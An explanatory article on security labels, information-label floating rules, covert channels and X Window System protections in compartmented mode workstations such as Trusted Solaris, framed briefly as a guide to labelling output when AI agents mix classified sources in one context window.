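# Cut-and-paste between security labels on compartmented mode workstations, and what it predicts for AI agents that mix levels in one context window

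## Security levels, compartments and the compartmented mode workstation

A compartmented mode workstation is a desktop computer, built from the late 1980s for intelligence analysts, that shows windows of differently classified material on one screen and controls what the user can copy between them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) commissioned the design, and several computer makers sold versions in the 1990s, of which Sun Microsystems' Trusted Solaris is the best documented. The workstations rely on an older scheme for marking sensitive information and a small piece of mathematics for comparing the marks.

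### Labels, dominance and the join

Governments sort secret information by the harm its disclosure could do. The United States uses three classifications, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, with UNCLASSIFIED below them. People receive clearances on the same scale after a background investigation. Someone with a SECRET clearance may see SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL documents but not TOP SECRET ones.

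A clearance does not give its holder access to everything at its level. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 survey of multilevel security, gives the example of Janet, who holds a SECRET clearance because she works on a cryptographic device. She may see that device's secrets, but not those about spy satellites or other people's cryptographic projects, because she has no need to know them. Compartments formalize this rule for the most sensitive material. The National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) defines a compartment as a class of information with need-to-know controls beyond those that normally come with its classification. The owner of the data approves each person's access in writing. Compartments are not ranked against one another.

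A label is a classification plus a set of compartments, possibly an empty set. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. In symbols, (c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂, where c is the classification and K the set of compartments. With two classifications, CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET, and two compartments, A and B, there are eight labels:

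| Label | Other labels that it dominates |
|---|---|
| CONFIDENTIAL | none |
| CONFIDENTIAL A | CONFIDENTIAL |
| CONFIDENTIAL B | CONFIDENTIAL |
| CONFIDENTIAL A B | CONFIDENTIAL, CONFIDENTIAL A, CONFIDENTIAL B |
| SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |
| SECRET A | CONFIDENTIAL, CONFIDENTIAL A, SECRET |
| SECRET B | CONFIDENTIAL, CONFIDENTIAL B, SECRET |
| SECRET A B | all seven |

SECRET does not dominate CONFIDENTIAL A, so a person with a SECRET clearance and no compartments cannot read a CONFIDENTIAL A file, even though CONFIDENTIAL is the lower classification. Neither label dominates the other in nine of the 28 possible pairs in the table.

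Suppose an analyst combines a CONFIDENTIAL A report with a SECRET B report. The result needs a label that dominates both, and the lowest such label is SECRET A B. This is the join, or least upper bound. It has the higher of the two classifications and all the compartments from both labels, so the join of (c₁, K₁) and (c₂, K₂) is (max(c₁, c₂), K₁ ∪ K₂). An ordering in which any two elements have a join and a highest element below both is called a lattice. The join can be higher than every label that went into it. Neither of the analyst's reports was labeled SECRET A B, and a colleague cleared to read only one of them might be unable to read the combination.

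The join is only a rule of thumb for how sensitive the combined text is. It can be too high, because it depends only on the labels of the sources, and the analyst may have taken one harmless sentence from the SECRET B report. It can also be too low, because a complete enough collection of unclassified facts can be classified. In an example from Williams (1992), *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, each soldier's location is unclassified, but the total troop strength in an area is classified.

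Real sets of labels are much larger than eight. Each new compartment doubles the number, so four classifications with ten compartments make 4,096 labels. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling*, a manual for the workstations' standard labelling software, assumes a system with up to 256 classifications and 128 bits for compartments. Most combinations are meaningless, so the authorities who approve a computer for a site also fix its accreditation range, the set of labels it may hold. Sometimes no label in the range dominates all the sources an analyst wants to combine, and Williams notes that there is then no legitimate way to combine them on that machine.

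### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the handling of classified paper into two rules for computers, and most later systems followed their model or a close variant. The rules govern how subjects, which are active things such as people and running programs, access objects, which are passive things such as files. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's (no reading up), and may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's (no writing down).

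The first rule was already used for paper documents. The second stops even a vetted officer from writing in a CONFIDENTIAL file, because her programs act with her permissions and she did not write them. Cryptosmith gives this reason in answer to the objection that the rule insults staff who have no intention of committing the crime of copying secrets into such a file.

The standard example is the Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function besides its useful one. An attacker hides a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens a document, in a CONFIDENTIAL file and asks a colleague with a TOP SECRET clearance to look at it. On an ordinary computer, the macro can copy the colleague's TOP SECRET files into a CONFIDENTIAL file that belongs to the attacker. The two rules prevent this at either level. If she opens the document in a word processor running at TOP SECRET, the macro can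 read her files but cannot write to anything CONFIDENTIAL. If she runs the word processor at CONFIDENTIAL, the macro can write to the attacker's file but cannot read her TOP SECRET files. Unlike ordinary file permissions, these rules cannot be switched off by her or the macro, so security engineers call them mandatory.

A program thus runs at its own label, which may be lower than its user's clearance. If a user with a SECRET clearance and approval for both A and B starts a program at SECRET A, the program can read from four of the eight labels in the table (CONFIDENTIAL, CONFIDENTIAL A, SECRET and SECRET A) and write to two (SECRET A and SECRET A B). It cannot access her SECRET B files, although she can.

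Together, the two rules mean that a program can write only to a label that dominates the join of the labels it has read. The destination must dominate the program's label, which must dominate the label of every source. Since the join is the lowest label that dominates every source, the destination must dominate the join as well. Of the labels in the table, a program that has read CONFIDENTIAL A and SECRET B files can write only to SECRET A B, however little of either file ends up in its output.

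Applied strictly, the second rule would prevent some ordinary office work. An analyst may need to move a paragraph that contains nothing SECRET from a SECRET document into a CONFIDENTIAL one. Practical systems therefore exempt a few programs from the rule. These programs belong to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. According to the National Computer Security Center, the base can enforce the policy only if administrators also enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. Designers try to keep the base small because they have to check all of it at the higher grades of assurance. Any program that lets a user copy text from a higher window to a lower one must be part of the base.

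### Who holds a clearance for what

How much depends on this machinery is a question of who uses the computer. The Defense Department recognised four modes of operation, defined by the users' clearances, their formal approvals for compartments and their need to know. In the simplest, dedicated mode, every user has all three for everything on the machine, and a locked door may be protection enough. The other three differ as follows:

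| Mode | Clearance | Formal access approval | Need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| System high | every user, for everything on the system | every user, for everything on the system | for some of it |
| Compartmented | every user, for the most restricted data on the system | for the data that the user is to see | for the data that the user is to see |
| Multilevel | some users lack it for part of the data | for the data that the user is to see | for the data that the user is to see |

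When a computer holding SECRET A and SECRET B files runs in system high mode, every user has a SECRET clearance and approval for both compartments, and the operators can treat the whole machine as SECRET A B. In compartmented mode, every user still has a SECRET clearance, but some are approved only for A. In multilevel mode, a user with only a CONFIDENTIAL clearance may use the same computer.

A system in compartmented mode relies less on its software for security than one in multilevel mode. The National Computer Security Center describes a "risk index", the gap between the least trusted user and the most sensitive data, and in compartmented mode users and data differ only in compartments. If the controls fail, a SECRET B file may reach someone who lacks approval for B, but that person has a SECRET clearance. The workstation's designers had much less reason to trust the software than the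 users, whom the government had already investigated to the highest level on the machine.

### From several computers to one screen

Before compartmented mode workstations existed, the safe course was to keep security levels physically separate. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force in the 1960s, described logging off a CONFIDENTIAL system, walking across a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a SECRET system, more than a dozen times a day. Other sites used one computer for separate SECRET and TOP SECRET shifts, and worried about what the earlier shift had left in memory or on the disk.

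Working across security levels is especially hard for analysts, who may have to combine sources with several labels into one report for readers with different clearances. With separate computers, they have to carry material between machines or retype it. A single system-high computer avoids this but puts the highest label on everything, so a report for a wider readership must be downgraded before it can leave the system. *MLS Tools* (1995), a list of products in use at Defense Department sites, shows what sellers thought customers wanted. Intelligence staff typically worked with TOP SECRET material in compartments, and operations staff with SECRET material. One workstation on the list connected to a network of each kind at the same time, so a user with the necessary clearance could see both.

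Later programmes for analysts started from the same complaint. Chen (2006), in *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin*, reported that the DIA wanted its analysts to view several classified and unclassified networks from one PC. AFCEA's *Desktop System Streamlines Analysis Work*, on the same programme, also mentions hardware savings and a smoother workflow. In 2008, Washington Technology's *Secret sharers gain security, time* reported that the National Security Agency still had contractors designing a single computer for work on multiple classified networks. Applying these motives to the 1980s is an inference, though a mild one.

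The DIA had issued a manual on the security of compartmented computing in June 1980. By the middle of the decade, commercial workstations were good enough that it wanted them on analysts' desks, and it asked the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor in Massachusetts, to find out what it would take to make them safe. MITRE's staff built a prototype while they wrote the security requirements, and tried out each requirement on it as they went. Cummings, Fullan and colleagues (April 1987) reported in *Compartmented Model Workstation* that they had found a workable approach to every requirement, and that unmodified commercial software could run on the modified system. This was the builders' assessment of their own prototype, and it showed that such a machine was possible but not how well analysts could work with it. John Woodward of MITRE set out the requirements for both system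 high and compartmented mode in a report to the DIA in November 1987.

*Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) describes two of the project's ideas that went beyond the textbook rules. A trusted window manager let a user work at several labels at once, and a second label on each piece of data was meant to keep analysts from overclassifying what they wrote. A Hewlett-Packard manager told Nextgov that on other systems of comparable rating, all the windows had to be at one level (*Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications*, 1996).

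Products soon followed. A government evaluation bulletin of June 1990, reproduced in *SecureWare Compartmented Mode Workstation Plus*, covers a version built on A/UX, Apple's variant of Unix. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then published the minimum evaluation criteria a workstation had to meet before a site could run it in compartmented mode. The DIA dates them to November 1991, but the bibliography in Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Installation and Configuration* gives March 1991. Because the intelligence agencies needed many of these machines and needed them to exchange data, the DIA also distributed standard software for translating labels between the words people read and the bits computers compare.

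By 1996 Nextgov counted five major vendors: Hewlett-Packard, the Santa Cruz Operation, Digital, IBM, and Sun with Trusted Solaris. Harris, one of the original developers, had already dropped out, and the DIA no longer backed the programme. The trade called the machines "B1-plus". B1 is the lowest class in the Defense Department's security criteria that requires labels and mandatory rules. The "plus" referred to additions such as the secure windows and a trusted path. A trusted path is a direct line between the user and the trusted computing base that other software cannot imitate.

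An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as those for reading files or sending messages. Its context window is the text the model processes to produce its next output. An agent that opens a CONFIDENTIAL A file and a SECRET B file has both in the same context window, and anything it then writes may draw on either. Someone has to decide what label that output should carry and who may lower it, as MITRE's engineers did for an analyst with two windows open on a screen.

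## How the sensitivity label and the information label were set and combined

### Why one label was not enough

On a standard secure system, each file has one label that serves two purposes. The computer compares it with a program's label to decide access, and readers use it to judge how sensitive the text is. Williams notes that these purposes can conflict, and in some situations the conflict may be unavoidable even in theory. The label has to be at least as high as anything that might be in the file to control access, but it should be no higher than what is actually there to inform readers accurately.

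Copying a file is enough to cause the conflict. If a program running at SECRET copies a CONFIDENTIAL file, the rule against writing down requires the copy to be SECRET, although the text is identical. John Woodward gave this example in a paper for a workshop on security labels, which Nazario (1990) published in *Security Labels for Open Systems*. He wrote that overclassification worried the intelligence agencies because their product is only useful if they can release it to people outside.

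Analysts have a harder version of the problem because they do not know at the start which sources they will use. With one fixed label, an analyst must guess the label of her report before she writes it. If she guesses too low, she cannot read everything she needs, and has to log in again at a higher level and upgrade the draft. If she guesses too high, the report is overclassified, and whoever downgrades it has to work out which of many sources went into it. Williams adds that sources may arrive in real time, and that weeding out unsuitable ones may be part of the job. In those cases nobody can predict the right label.

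Classified documents also carry markings that are neither classifications nor compartments. NOFORN means not releasable to foreign nationals, PROPIN means the text contains a company's proprietary information, and ORCON means the originator controls further distribution. A site could turn NOFORN into a compartment and approve every American user for it, but Woodward objected that originators grant exceptions. For example, one foreign officer may be allowed to see one NOFORN report. If the administrator removes the compartment from the report, every foreigner on the system can read it, and if she gives the officer the compartment, he can read every NOFORN report. She could create a compartment for each pair of officer and report, but she would have to do this constantly and might run out of compartments. Some codewords do not restrict access at all, so treating them as compartments makes even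 less sense.

Release markings are also awkward because they widen access, whereas compartments narrow it. REL C1 means releasable to country 1. Woodward showed that compartments can express this if each one means "not releasable" to a particular country. With three foreign countries on the system, a report marked REL C1 gets the compartments "not releasable to country 2" and "not releasable to country 3". Citizens of country 1 hold exactly those two compartments, so they can read the report. Citizens of country 2 hold the compartments for countries 1 and 3, so they lack one that the report requires and cannot read it. The scheme works, but it is very confusing and still can't handle exceptions.

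An alternative, called a high-water mark policy, is to keep one label, which the trusted computing base raises to the join whenever new data flows in. A draft's label then starts low and rises only as far as its sources require. Williams points out that a program's label must never rise above its user's clearance, and that most policies of this kind unavoidably create a hidden signalling path. A colleague who could open the draft in the morning might also be locked out by the afternoon.

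### Two labels on every file and program

In 1987 Woodward proposed using both kinds of label at once. Every file and running program has a fixed sensitivity label, which decides access, and a floating information label, which records how sensitive the data inside is. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his paper *Exploiting the Dual Nature of Sensitivity Labels* under a conference held that April (*8th S&P 1987*), and his November report to the DIA made the information label a requirement. The two labels are usually written IL[SL], with the sensitivity label in brackets. A file at SECRET A[TOP SECRET A B] holds SECRET A data, but only a program running at TOP SECRET A B or above may read it. Sun Microsystems' *Trusted Solaris Label Administration* (1997) calls the pair a CMW label, after the compartmented mode workstation.

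Woodward compared the two labels in a table, on which this one is based:

| | Information label | Sensitivity label |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | the data in a file or program | the file or program itself |
| Contents | classification, compartments and markings | classification and compartments |
| On creation | UNCLASSIFIED, because there is no data yet | the creating program's label |
| Later changes | rises automatically on reads and writes | none, except by special privilege |
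| When the file is emptied | returns to UNCLASSIFIED | stays the same |

The sensitivity label of a new file has to come from the program that creates it. If a SECRET program could create CONFIDENTIAL files, it could send a message to a CONFIDENTIAL program by choosing whether to create them. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Label Administration*, a later edition of the manual, a program in Trusted Solaris usually took its label from the workspace in which the user started it, so a user with a high clearance could work at a lower label. Users needed one authorization to raise an existing file's sensitivity label and a different one to lower it.

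The two labels solve the analyst's guessing problem by letting her work at the highest label she is allowed. Woodward's example is a user cleared for TOP SECRET with compartments A, B and C. She can read everything she might need, and her report automatically gets the sensitivity label TOP SECRET A B C. When she finishes, the information label contains the codewords for A and B but not C, so she can see that nothing from C went into the report. She can then have the sensitivity label lowered. Woodward called the information label a "downgrading hypothesis", a suggested label to guide the person doing the downgrading. *Dual labels revisited* (Graubart, 1988) similarly argued that a user could stay at one level, handle data from lower levels, and still have the results marked properly. Both men worked for MITRE, which had designed the scheme, and Woodward supported his case with diagrams but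 gave no counts of how often the information label was right.

Woodward also considered networks. Suppose a computer evaluated at B1 sends a CONFIDENTIAL file to one at A1, the highest grade of assurance. The B1 machine also holds SECRET data and may have mislabeled the file, so the A1 machine has to treat it as SECRET to be safe. A single label would lose the original marking, so the file carries two and arrives as CONFIDENTIAL[SECRET].

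Accurate markings mattered more for printed pages and mail than for access control. Sun's manual shows information labels on printer banner pages, in mail headers and on exported material. The manual left their use up to each site, and Sun later removed them from Trusted Solaris.

### The floating rule, step by step

Deborah Bodeau and Jonathan Millen turned the design into a formal model, which Williams summarizes. It has one main rule, which applies whenever an operation is meant to move information from E1 to E2, where each is a file or a program. Write ≥ for "dominates" and ∨ for the join:

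- The system allows the flow only if SL(E2) ≥ SL(E1).
- If it allows the flow, IL(E2) becomes IL(E1) ∨ IL(E2).

In the model, a new file or program gets the user's login level as its sensitivity label, which never changes. Its information label starts at the lowest possible value and can only rise.

The rule also guarantees that the classification and compartments in an information label never exceed the sensitivity label paired with it. Suppose this is true of E1 and E2 before information flows from E1 to E2. The system allows the flow only after checking that SL(E2) dominates SL(E1), so SL(E2) dominates IL(E1) as well as IL(E2). It therefore dominates their join, the lowest label that dominates both, which becomes the new IL(E2). The guarantee does not cover markings because sensitivity labels do not contain any.

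Take an analyst who logs in at TOP SECRET A B and writes a draft from two reports, one CONFIDENTIAL A and the other SECRET B. Every flow passes through her text editor, which has labels of its own:

| Step | Text editor | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| She starts the editor and creates an empty draft | UNCLASSIFIED[TOP SECRET A B] | UNCLASSIFIED[TOP SECRET A B] |
| The editor reads the CONFIDENTIAL A report | CONFIDENTIAL A[TOP SECRET A B] | UNCLASSIFIED[TOP SECRET A B] |
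| She copies a paragraph into the draft and saves it | CONFIDENTIAL A[TOP SECRET A B] | CONFIDENTIAL A[TOP SECRET A B] |
| The editor reads the SECRET B report | SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B] | CONFIDENTIAL A[TOP SECRET A B] |
| She copies a paragraph into the draft and saves it | SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B] | SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B] |
| She deletes the SECRET B paragraph and saves the draft | SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B] | SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B] |

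The system allows both reads because TOP SECRET A B dominates CONFIDENTIAL A and SECRET B. The reports' labels do not change, since data flows only out of them. The system would not let her save her draft over the CONFIDENTIAL A report, because CONFIDENTIAL A does not dominate TOP SECRET A B. After she has copied from both reports, the draft's information label is SECRET A B, the join of its sources' labels, which is one classification lower than its sensitivity label.

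After the last step, the draft contains only CONFIDENTIAL A text, but its information label is still SECRET A B, because the rule never lowers a label when data leaves a file. Copying the remaining paragraph into a new file does not help, since the new file takes on the old file's label. Emptying the draft resets its label, but the next save from the same editor raises it again, because the editor's own label is SECRET A B. To get an accurate label, she has to start a new editor and copy the paragraph again from the CONFIDENTIAL A report.

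The editor's label raises the labels of unrelated files even if she never copies anything from the SECRET B report. If she opens the report to check a date and then uses the same editor for a memo about parking, the memo becomes SECRET A B the first time she saves it. Anyone who later copies from the memo passes the label on. Security engineers call this label creep, the tendency of floating labels to rise until most data has a higher label than its content warrants. How far labels rise depends on the analyst's habits as well as on the rule, because an analyst who often closes and reopens programs will have more accurate labels than one who leaves an editor running all day.

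Woodward suggested giving suspect programs, such as those downloaded from bulletin boards, an information label with a unique marking. Any file that such a program secretly changed would then pick up the marking, and an administrator could find the changed files by scanning for it. Some software for AI agents now applies the same floating rule to a context window.

### Markings that do not simply add up

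The join works well for compartments, because data that combines A and B belongs in both. For release markings, though, if one paragraph is releasable only to country 1 and another only to country 2, the combined text is releasable to neither. The DIA used the term "adjudication" for finding the right label for merged data.

The workstation handled every case with the same two operations. Each classification had a number, and the combined label took the higher one. Compartments and markings were strings of bits, which the system combined with a logical "or", so a bit was 1 in the result if it was 1 in either source. The machine had no list of rules for combining particular markings, such as ORCON and PROPIN, so the people who wrote a site's encodings file, which translated between words and bits, had to choose bit patterns for which "or" gave the right answer. Woodward also wrote the manual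 for this file. The Defense Intelligence Agency published the manual for vendors, assuming up to 128 bits for markings in addition to the 128 for compartments.

The bit patterns below come from Oracle's copy of the manual, with real markings in place of some of its placeholder words:

| First source | Second source | Bits combined | Marking on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROPIN (10) | ORCON (01) | 11 | PROPIN ORCON |
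| REL C1 (01) | REL C2 (10) | 11 | no release marking |
| REL C1 (01) | REL C1 and REL C2 (00) | 01 | REL C1 |
| a word (10) | a higher-ranked word (11) | 11 | the higher-ranked word only |
| word X (10) | word Y (01) | 11 | word Z, defined as "X and Y together" |
| word V (10) | any label without V (01) | 11 | word W |

In the manual's terms, PROPIN and ORCON are normal words, for which a 1 means that the word is present. The release markings are inverse words, for which a 0 means that the word is present, so a release marking survives only if it was on both sources. As in Woodward's refusal compartments, a 1 means "not releasable to this country", but here the encodings file hides the arithmetic and the user sees only "REL C1". The result is still a least upper bound of the bit patterns, though not of the words that people read. In this ordering, text releasable to one country counts as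 more sensitive than text releasable to two.

In the table's last row, word V describes a document only until anything else is mixed into it, and then W replaces V. Other patterns keep the original two words and add a third.

If a new file started with no release markings, its inverse bits would all be 1. The first REL C1 paragraph that a user pasted into it would lose its marking, because "or" would combine the paragraph's 0 with the file's 1 to give 1. The Defense Intelligence Agency avoided this by defining the starting label as one that every other information label dominates, so the inverse bits in an empty file have to be 0. Taken literally, those 0s mean that an empty file is releasable to every country on the list. The encodings can keep this off the screen by giving a word a minimum classification below which the system does not display it. This is why release markings do not appear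 on UNCLASSIFIED data, although the bits are there.

A mistake in the encodings file could mislabel text without any error message. If an administrator encoded REL C1 as a normal word, with a 1 for "releasable", then merging a releasable paragraph with an unreleasable one would mark the whole text as releasable to country 1. The software can refuse a word below a certain classification, require one word to appear with another, or forbid two words in the same label, but it cannot check that a bit pattern correctly represents the policy.

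### How much flow to assume

In the worked example, the editor's label rose because the editor had read a file, whether or not any of that file reached the draft. Every floating label depends on a similar decision about which flows to count. Robinson and Wiseman (1994) studied this question at Britain's Defence Research Agency in *Using security models to investigate CMW design and implementation*, because vendors had implemented the two-label design in different ways. Their models treat every possible flow of information as an actual one. Some are more pessimistic than others, so each gives a different guarantee about the accuracy of a label.

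Suppose the analyst has both reports open as separate documents in her editor, and she saves the CONFIDENTIAL A text without touching the other. A system that treats the editor as one container labels the saved file SECRET A B. That label is too high, but given the sources' labels it can never be too low, whatever the editor did internally. A system could instead label each open document separately and save the file as CONFIDENTIAL A, which is correct if the editor keeps the documents apart. If the editor has a fault, or an attacker has tampered with it, SECRET B text may end up in a file labeled CONFIDENTIAL A. The separate labels are therefore trustworthy only if the editor is part of the trusted computing base, which designers try to keep small.

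The system can also overestimate what a program has read. A program running at TOP SECRET A B is allowed to read every file at or below that label. If the system assumes that it has read them all, the program and everything it writes get the information label TOP SECRET A B, the same as the program's sensitivity label. The information label is then never too low, but it adds nothing to the sensitivity label.

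Even a single line of program code raises the problem. Williams takes an example from Dorothy Denning's work on information flow in the 1970s:

if a = 0 then b := c

When a is 0, the program copies c into b, so b needs a label at least as high as c's. When a is not 0, the program copies nothing, but someone who knows c and sees that b differs from it learns that a is not 0. Information about a has then reached b without any copying. A system that raises b's label only when the copy happens misses this flow. A pessimistic system raises b's label to the join of a, b and c in both cases. The resulting label is more often too high, but the system catches the hidden flow, and the label no longer depends on the value of a.

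### The signalling path in floating labels

If a label depends on secret data, malicious programs can use it as a covert channel, a path for passing information around the access controls. Suppose a system has a single floating label on each file, and an attacker has planted one program running at SECRET and another at CONFIDENTIAL. The CONFIDENTIAL program creates eight files. To send an eight-bit letter, the SECRET program writes something into the files that stand for 1s and leaves the others alone. The system allows the writes but raises the labels of those files to SECRET. The CONFIDENTIAL program then tries to open all eight files and records a 1 for each refusal and a 0 for each success. The channel exists because the system raises the labels and enforces them, which is why Williams writes that most high-water mark policies force such channels to exist rather than merely permit them.

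This attack fails with two labels. Sensitivity labels do not float, so the SECRET program cannot write to a CONFIDENTIAL file. A weaker version still works between programs that share a sensitivity label. Suppose both programs run at TOP SECRET A B, and the first has read a SECRET B file while the second has read nothing. The first program encodes a letter from that file by writing to some of eight empty files, which raises their information labels to SECRET B. The second program looks up the labels of all eight files without opening them. Under the rule, no data has flowed into the second program, so its information label stays UNCLASSIFIED. It works out the letter from the labels and writes it to a new file, which is then labeled UNCLASSIFIED[TOP SECRET A B] but contains SECRET B data.

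The information label on that file is false, but anyone who can read the file could also have read the original. Williams writes that the channel can produce wrong information labels but cannot break the access policy that the fixed labels enforce. He adds that a channel is easier to accept if it is slow and no application on the system can exploit it. The Defense Department's criteria require covert channel analysis only from class B2 upward. The workstations were B1 machines with additions, so evaluators would have objected only to flagrant cases. Everyone who used them in compartmented mode also had a clearance for the most sensitive data on the machine. Bodeau and Millen did not hide the channel, since its existence follows from their model, and Williams thought this proper for a policy that could be misused.

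The argument is sound as long as information labels are used only to inform people. But Woodward also wanted people to use them as a guide when lowering sensitivity labels, which weakens the argument. If a user trusts the false UNCLASSIFIED label and has the file's sensitivity label lowered to match, the SECRET B data gets out. The two programs break no access rule, but they give false evidence to a person who is allowed to make an exception to one. The remaining protection therefore depends on what that person checks.

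### When the join is too low

Label creep and pessimism make labels too high, but the join can be too low for aggregated data, even if the system tracks every flow perfectly. In the troop example, if a user pastes a thousand soldiers' locations into one file, the floating rule computes the join of a thousand UNCLASSIFIED labels, which is UNCLASSIFIED, although the collection is more sensitive than any single location.

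Williams describes a general approach in which a function g assigns a label to each set of items instead of to each item. He expects g to have two properties. First, adding items never lowers the label, so if H is part of K, then g(H) ≤ g(K). Second, if g(A) ≤ g(B), then g(A ∪ C) ≤ g(B ∪ C) for any C. His reason is that a person cleared for B and C together may already read A and C separately and can combine them herself.

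The second property is reasonable, but it rules out the troop example. Let A be one soldier's location, and let B and C both be another soldier's location. Both locations are UNCLASSIFIED, so g(A) ≤ g(B). By the second property, the two locations together can be no higher than the second one alone, which is UNCLASSIFIED. Repeating the step for each remaining soldier leaves the whole army's locations UNCLASSIFIED. This matches practice, because classifying the full list does not stop people from compiling it if they may look up each location. A site that wants to protect the full list has to restrict the individual locations or the number of them that one person can get.

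Williams gives several ways to handle aggregation. A site can divide the items among many compartments, so that locations in the north carry one compartment and those in the south another. The join of their labels then has both compartments, and only people approved for both can read the combined list. Ordinary labels can then control aggregation, but they also restrict items that were harmless. A site can also put all the locations in a SECRET container, from which a trusted program releases them one at a time. A third way is for a database to record each user's queries, release the first few items at the lower label and refuse the rest.

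The floating label can do part of this if the system uses it to decide access. The "Chinese wall" policy for stock market analysts, which Brewer and Nash described in 1989, bars an analyst who has inside information about one company from dealing with its competitors. Williams models it with a compartment for each company and an information label for each analyst, which starts empty and gains a company's compartment when she reads its files. The accreditation range excludes any label with two companies from the same industry. An analyst who has read a bank's files can still read an oil company's, but the system refuses to open a second bank's because her label would leave the range. The workstations only recorded the information label and did not use it to refuse access.

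Users can also work out a classified fact that none of the items they read contains, which is known as the inference problem. If an item's total cost and unit price are both unclassified, a user can look up both and divide to get the quantity, which may be classified. Williams suggests that a site could classify one of the two facts, prevent uncleared users from looking up both, or have the database classify each answer according to what the user has already asked. Some facts are harder to label because they have no lowest safe label. Williams imagines an item that lets people approved for compartment a work out something in compartment b, and lets people approved for p work out something in q. The item is safe with the label {a, b}, whose readers may know the b secret anyway, and also with {p, q}. Neither label dominates the other, and the only label below both is the empty one, which would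 let everybody read the item.

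## How the window system separated data at different labels on one screen

The floating rule can raise a label only if the system detects that data has moved. Files are easy to monitor because every read and write goes through the operating system. But programs on a workstation could also pass data to one another through the software that drew their windows. Unix workstations mostly used the X Window System, or X, in which one program, the X server, controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Every other program with a window is a client, which sends the server requests, such as one to draw a line, and receives events, such as keystrokes and mouse clicks.

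### What one X program could do to another

X's designers wanted programs to work together and left security policy to others. In *Securing The X Window System With SELinux*, a study for the US National Security Agency, Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance (2003) found that the server restricted which programs could connect but not what they did afterwards. The protocol has 120 operations on at least 15 types of object. Any connected program could read the state of any object, watch all input and manipulate any window.

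Suppose an analyst has a SECRET B report open in an editor while a hostile program runs at CONFIDENTIAL A in another window. The operating system stops the hostile program from opening the report's file, but the program can request an image of the editor's window from the X server, as screenshot tools do. If the server blocked that request, the program could open a new window with no background on top of the editor. X leaves the old pixels in place, so the new window contains a copy of the report, and the program can read its own window.

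The hostile program can also cover the screen with an invisible window that catches keystrokes, then pass them on to the editor so that the analyst notices nothing. It can also forge keystrokes, so if she has a command window open at SECRET B, the program can type commands into it that run with SECRET B permissions.

The selection, the text a user has highlighted for copying, is just as exposed. When the analyst highlights a sentence, her editor registers with the server as the selection's owner, but no text moves yet. When she pastes, the receiving program asks the server for the selection, and the server forwards the request to the editor. The editor then writes the sentence into a property (a named piece of data attached to a window) on the receiving program's window. Any program can send that request at any moment, whether or not she has pasted anything. Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues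 (2004) point out in *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* that the server cannot distinguish such a request from one made for a real paste. Some harmless programs, such as clipboard managers, routinely collect copied text this way.

None of this breaks a rule that the operating system enforces, because the operating system can detect only two programs that each exchange data with the X server. If it applied the rules to the server as well, the server could serve only one label. A client reads from the server, so the client's label must dominate the server's. The client also writes to the server, so the server's label must dominate the client's. Both can be true only if the labels are equal. To show several labels on one screen, a workstation needs either one server that is exempt from the rules and enforces them itself, or a separate server for each label. Sun and Apple built the first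 kind, and the defence contractor TRW built the second.

Ordinary X kept most of these weaknesses. The X developer Keith Packard listed X's attack surface in 2015 or later, while working at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. His list, in *Securing X*, includes monitoring and faking input, capturing the screen, and capturing or replacing copied text. One of his simple fixes, turning off the extensions that let programs fake input, would break accessibility tools.

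### Trusted Solaris: one server that checks labels

In March 1991 Apple had the only evaluated compartmented mode workstation. Flax (1991), writing from Apple in *Unix security additions*, reported that the company had extensively modified the X server and the window manager, the program that draws window frames and lets users move windows. Sun was doing similar work. Epstein's (1992) annotated bibliography of secure window systems lists an early Sun draft called *LInX*, a "Less INsecure X Server".

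In Trusted Solaris, every window, property and pixmap (an image held off the screen) has a sensitivity label, which it gets from the program that created it. Oracle gives three mandatory rules:

- A program may change a window or pixmap only if their labels are equal.
- A program may refer to a window only if their labels are equal.
- A program may read a property if the program's label dominates the property's.

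The hostile CONFIDENTIAL A program can no longer copy the SECRET B editor's window, draw on it or type into it, because the program cannot refer to that window. In ordinary X, programs refer to windows by number, and a program can guess a number it has not been given. Under these rules, a correct guess does not give the program access to the window.

The rule for windows is stricter than the rule for files. A CONFIDENTIAL program may write to a SECRET file but may not draw in a SECRET window. This is probably because the program could otherwise show false text to someone working at SECRET.

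Trusted Solaris also keeps separate copies of some objects for each label, a technique called polyinstantiation. According to Oracle's *Trusted X Window System*, it applies to windows, properties, selections and sessions of ToolTalk, Sun's system for messages between programs. Two programs at different labels can each store a property under the same name on the same window without overwriting the other's. Programs need no changes, since each one gets its own label's copy when it uses the usual name. Labels also protect text being pasted. If the SECRET B editor answered a request from the CONFIDENTIAL A program, the property containing the text would be SECRET B, and the program could not read it.

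An administrator can exempt properties by listing them in a policy file. Oracle still described this arrangement in its October 2017 manual. When a user pastes from one label to another, a trusted program called the Selection Manager intervenes and normally asks for confirmation.

Keyboard focus, which determines the window that receives what the user types, needed its own controls. If the focus moves without her noticing, she can type SECRET B text into a CONFIDENTIAL A program without any copying. Menus and some dialog boxes are a particular danger because they bypass the window manager and appear wherever their program puts them. OpenIndiana's *Trusted X Window System Security Policy*, which covers Trusted Extensions, the successor to Trusted Solaris, states that such a window cannot take the focus away from another client. A program that wants to move the focus must already have it or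 hold a special privilege. To move the mouse pointer into a window, a program needs access to that window and control of the pointer.

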